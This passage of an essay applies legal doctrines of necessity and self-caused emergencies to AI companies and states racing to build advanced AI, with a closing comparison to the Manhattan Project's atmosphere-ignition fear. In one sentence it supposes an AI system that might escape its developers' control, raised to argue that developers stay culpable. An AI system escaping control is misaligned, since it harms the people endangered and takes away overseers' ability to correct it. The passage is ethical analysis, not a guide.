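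The point about late entrants is weak under California's rule, which covers contributing to an emergency as well as starting one. Anthropic did not start the race, but it may well have sped it up. Its founders also had more warning than OpenAI's, because they had already seen what followed OpenAI's arrival, while OpenAI's founders could only guess how Google would respond to a new competitor. A small company that stayed well behind the leaders could more plausibly claim to have contributed little.

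The point about past fault has much better support. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, Robinson (1985) imagines a man whose camper van has a faulty exhaust that starts a forest fire. To contain the fire, he burns a firebreak across someone else's land. Some American states would deny him a defence to arson because he helped to cause the fire, even if he was not at fault. Robinson considers this plainly wrong, since a blameless person does not become guilty just by helping to cause the danger.

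Other states deny the defence only to people who were at fault, but Robinson asks what the fault has to concern. The man may have been careless about repairing the exhaust without having any reason to expect a fire, let alone one that threatened a town. The same question arises for AI companies, whose founders could have been careless about provoking competitors, about the effect of competition on safety, or about ending up with a choice between building a dangerous system and letting a rival build it. Evidence that they should have foreseen competition does not show that they should have foreseen that choice.

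Robinson also found an anomaly in the Model Penal Code. People who recklessly or negligently caused the emergency lose the defence for some offences, but the section does not mention people who caused it on purpose. Read literally, it lets someone who started a fire deliberately keep a defence that someone who started one carelessly would lose.

His solution is to judge the earlier and later acts separately. Burning the firebreak is justified whoever started the fire, because the town needs it either way. If the law made this a crime for the man who started the fire, he would have less reason to save the town, the landowner could lawfully stop him, and a neighbour who helped him burn the field would be acting lawfully while he committed arson. But the law can still punish him for causing the fire, according to what he intended or foresaw when he caused it. If he started it to create an excuse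 for burning an enemy's land, he is guilty of burning that land intentionally. If he only knew that this might happen, he is guilty of burning it recklessly.

Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, reaches a similar conclusion with the example of Alice, who hates a farmer called Ben and blows up a dam so that somebody will have to flood his farm to save a town downstream. Alexander thinks her guilt lies in blowing up the dam, and that once it has burst, she should divert the water onto the farm. She may even have a duty to do so, because she put the town in danger.

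If Robinson and Alexander are right, the history of the AI race does not determine what a company should do next. If careful building is the lesser evil, it is the lesser evil for OpenAI as much as for a new company. But on Alexander's view of duty, people who create a danger owe more help to those they endanger than bystanders do. A company that sped up the race may therefore have to sacrifice more to slow it down than a blameless company would, and it cannot assume that building is the best way to help.

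The separation is less clear for AI than for the dam. Alice blows up the dam once and diverts the water once. An AI company releases a model because its rivals are close behind. The release makes the rivals hurry, which gives the company a reason to release the next model. Each release is therefore both a response to one emergency and a cause of the next. A company that asks only whether its next release is justified, given the current state of the race, will leave out part of the harm.

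Robinson's solution also depends on holding someone responsible for the earlier act. Starting an AI company is not a crime, as arson is, and no court fines people for intensifying a race. Robinson accepts that removing the later defence might deter some schemers, though he would rather punish the original scheme. With AI, if critics stop objecting to the later act, nobody may be held responsible for either one. That is a good reason to make developers liable for the risks they create, but it does not make it right to choose the worse option.

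The closest parallel for a state is another of Alexander's examples. Bertha writes to Ben that she will kill him the next time she sees him. When they meet, he draws a gun in terror, as she had hoped, and she shoots him first. Ben has done nothing wrong, so Alexander thinks Bertha's shot can at most be excused, meaning it was wrong but she is not to blame for it at that moment. He is more lenient towards someone who taunts a man into a murderous attack, because the attacker has no good reason to respond that way.

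A government that announces a race for dominance and then cites its rival's response to justify racing is like Bertha if the rival is acting out of reasonable fear. If the rival wanted dominance all along, the government has a much better case. If China starts racing because the United States does, as Rendall and colleagues fear, Americans will have helped to create the emergency they cite. Unlike Bertha, they may not have intended this, so the charge would be recklessness.

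On the present evidence, the leading companies fail the condition in California's version, because they have contributed substantially to the race. Whether the United States also fails it is disputed, because that depends on what China would have done otherwise.

### Permission, blame and compensation

An act can be permissible even if the person who does it is to blame for the situation. Alice is right to divert the water, though she is to blame for making it necessary. A company could likewise be right to continue building and still deserve blame for helping to create the race. An engineer who joined it last month might deserve very little of that blame. A company could also do the wrong thing without being to blame, if it judged its rivals carefully and honestly but was wrong about them.

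Losing control of an AI system would not excuse its developer either. Alexander discusses a driver, Mr Decina, who has an epileptic fit at the wheel and crashes. Decina is not responsible for what he does while unconscious, but he is culpable for setting out if he knew he might have a fit and drove without taking his medication. Similarly, a company that trains a system knowing it might escape cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody was in control when the harm happened.

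Alexander thinks Decina is equally culpable whether or not he hits anyone. On that view, a company that recklessly risks a catastrophe is just as much to blame if nothing goes wrong. Robinson gives more weight to results, and would hold the man with the firebreak liable for the damage he actually caused.

Someone who acted permissibly may still owe compensation. The American Law Institute's code leaves civil claims intact even when conduct is justified. According to course notes from Lewis & Clark Law School, private necessity allows a person to enter someone else's land to escape danger and stay until the danger passes, but it is no defence to a claim for actual damage. Robinson describes a compromise by the legal scholar George Fletcher, under which people at fault for an emergency keep their justification but pay for the harm.

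Compensating people after the harm can work for many of the smaller harms from AI. A developer could be right to test a dangerous model and still owe money to a company that the model attacked. Nobody could be compensated after extinction, so any compensation for that risk would have to come first, perhaps as a guaranteed share of the benefits for everyone who bears it.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

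During the Second World War, Manhattan Project scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Some also feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) that he and Robert Oppenheimer discussed this danger in 1942. He wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". They agreed that nobody should make the bomb unless calculations firmly ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

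The novelist Pearl Buck reported a different rule in 1959, after interviewing Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the problem, later denied that such a probability ever existed and said that ignition was impossible. The number may therefore be a misunderstanding. The remark about the Nazis is better documented, but Compton published it 14 years after the conversation, so it is better evidence of his beliefs in 1956 than of his words in 1942. If Compton did set the limit that Buck reported, the 10 percent risk that some AI researchers accept is more than 30,000 times as high.

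Häggström treats the Konopinski report, in which three physicists called for further work on the problem, as a sign that the project went ahead despite unresolved doubts. But the report he cites is dated 1946, and the first test took place in July 1945. The people in charge cannot have ignored a call for further work that the physicists had not yet published, although they may have heard similar doubts during the war. The report is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than it first appears.

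Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, so the fear of a German bomb could no longer justify it. The United States was still fighting Japan, and its leaders could argue that the bomb would shorten the war. But that was a new lesser-evil argument, and a longer war with Japan was a smaller evil than Nazi rule. By Compton's standard, even Nazi rule could not justify a real chance of ending humanity, so a longer war could not either. The test was defensible on that standard only if the physicists had good reason to be confident that the atmosphere would not ignite. They could base that confidence on calculations about known nuclear reactions, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what a superintelligence would do.

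### What a forced choice would still require

Even a developer or a state that met every condition would still have duties to the people it endangered.

Anyone who justifies a risk as the lesser evil should keep looking for alternatives, because a choice that is forced this year may not be forced next year. A government should keep funding research on verification, and a company should keep lobbying for binding rules. If either stops looking, it can no longer claim to have no reasonable alternative, because it does not know whether one has appeared.

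Under Stephen's rule, a person may do no more than is reasonably necessary. A company may need a powerful model to study alignment without needing to sell it or use it to build a stronger one. Each of these further steps adds risk and needs its own justification. Similarly, a state that fears falling behind might have reason to match its rival, but not to race as far ahead as possible.

**Developers should disclose the risk.** Alexander blames Bertha for writing the threatening letter, and also for failing to tell Ben afterwards that it was a hoax. People who do not know about a danger cannot protect themselves or object to it. Developers should therefore publish their risk estimates, including the risk they expect from rivals, and explain how they reached them. They could withhold details that would help a thief or a hostile state, as long as an independent body could examine those details.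 Where there is time, they should also ask a public authority to decide before they act, as the twins' doctors did.

**The work should stop when the reason for it lapses.** Under the American Law Institute's code, someone who locks up an attacker in self-defence must take all reasonable steps to end the confinement as soon as he knows it is safe to do so. The Manhattan Project continued after its first justification had gone. This can happen easily because a large project already has staff, money and a schedule, and its leaders can usually find another reason to finish it. Developers could guard against this by stating in advance which facts would make them stop. A company that builds because of a careless rival might name a verified agreement that binds the rival, or evidence that its own system is no safer than the rival's. If either came about, the company would need a new justification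 that met all the conditions before it could continue.
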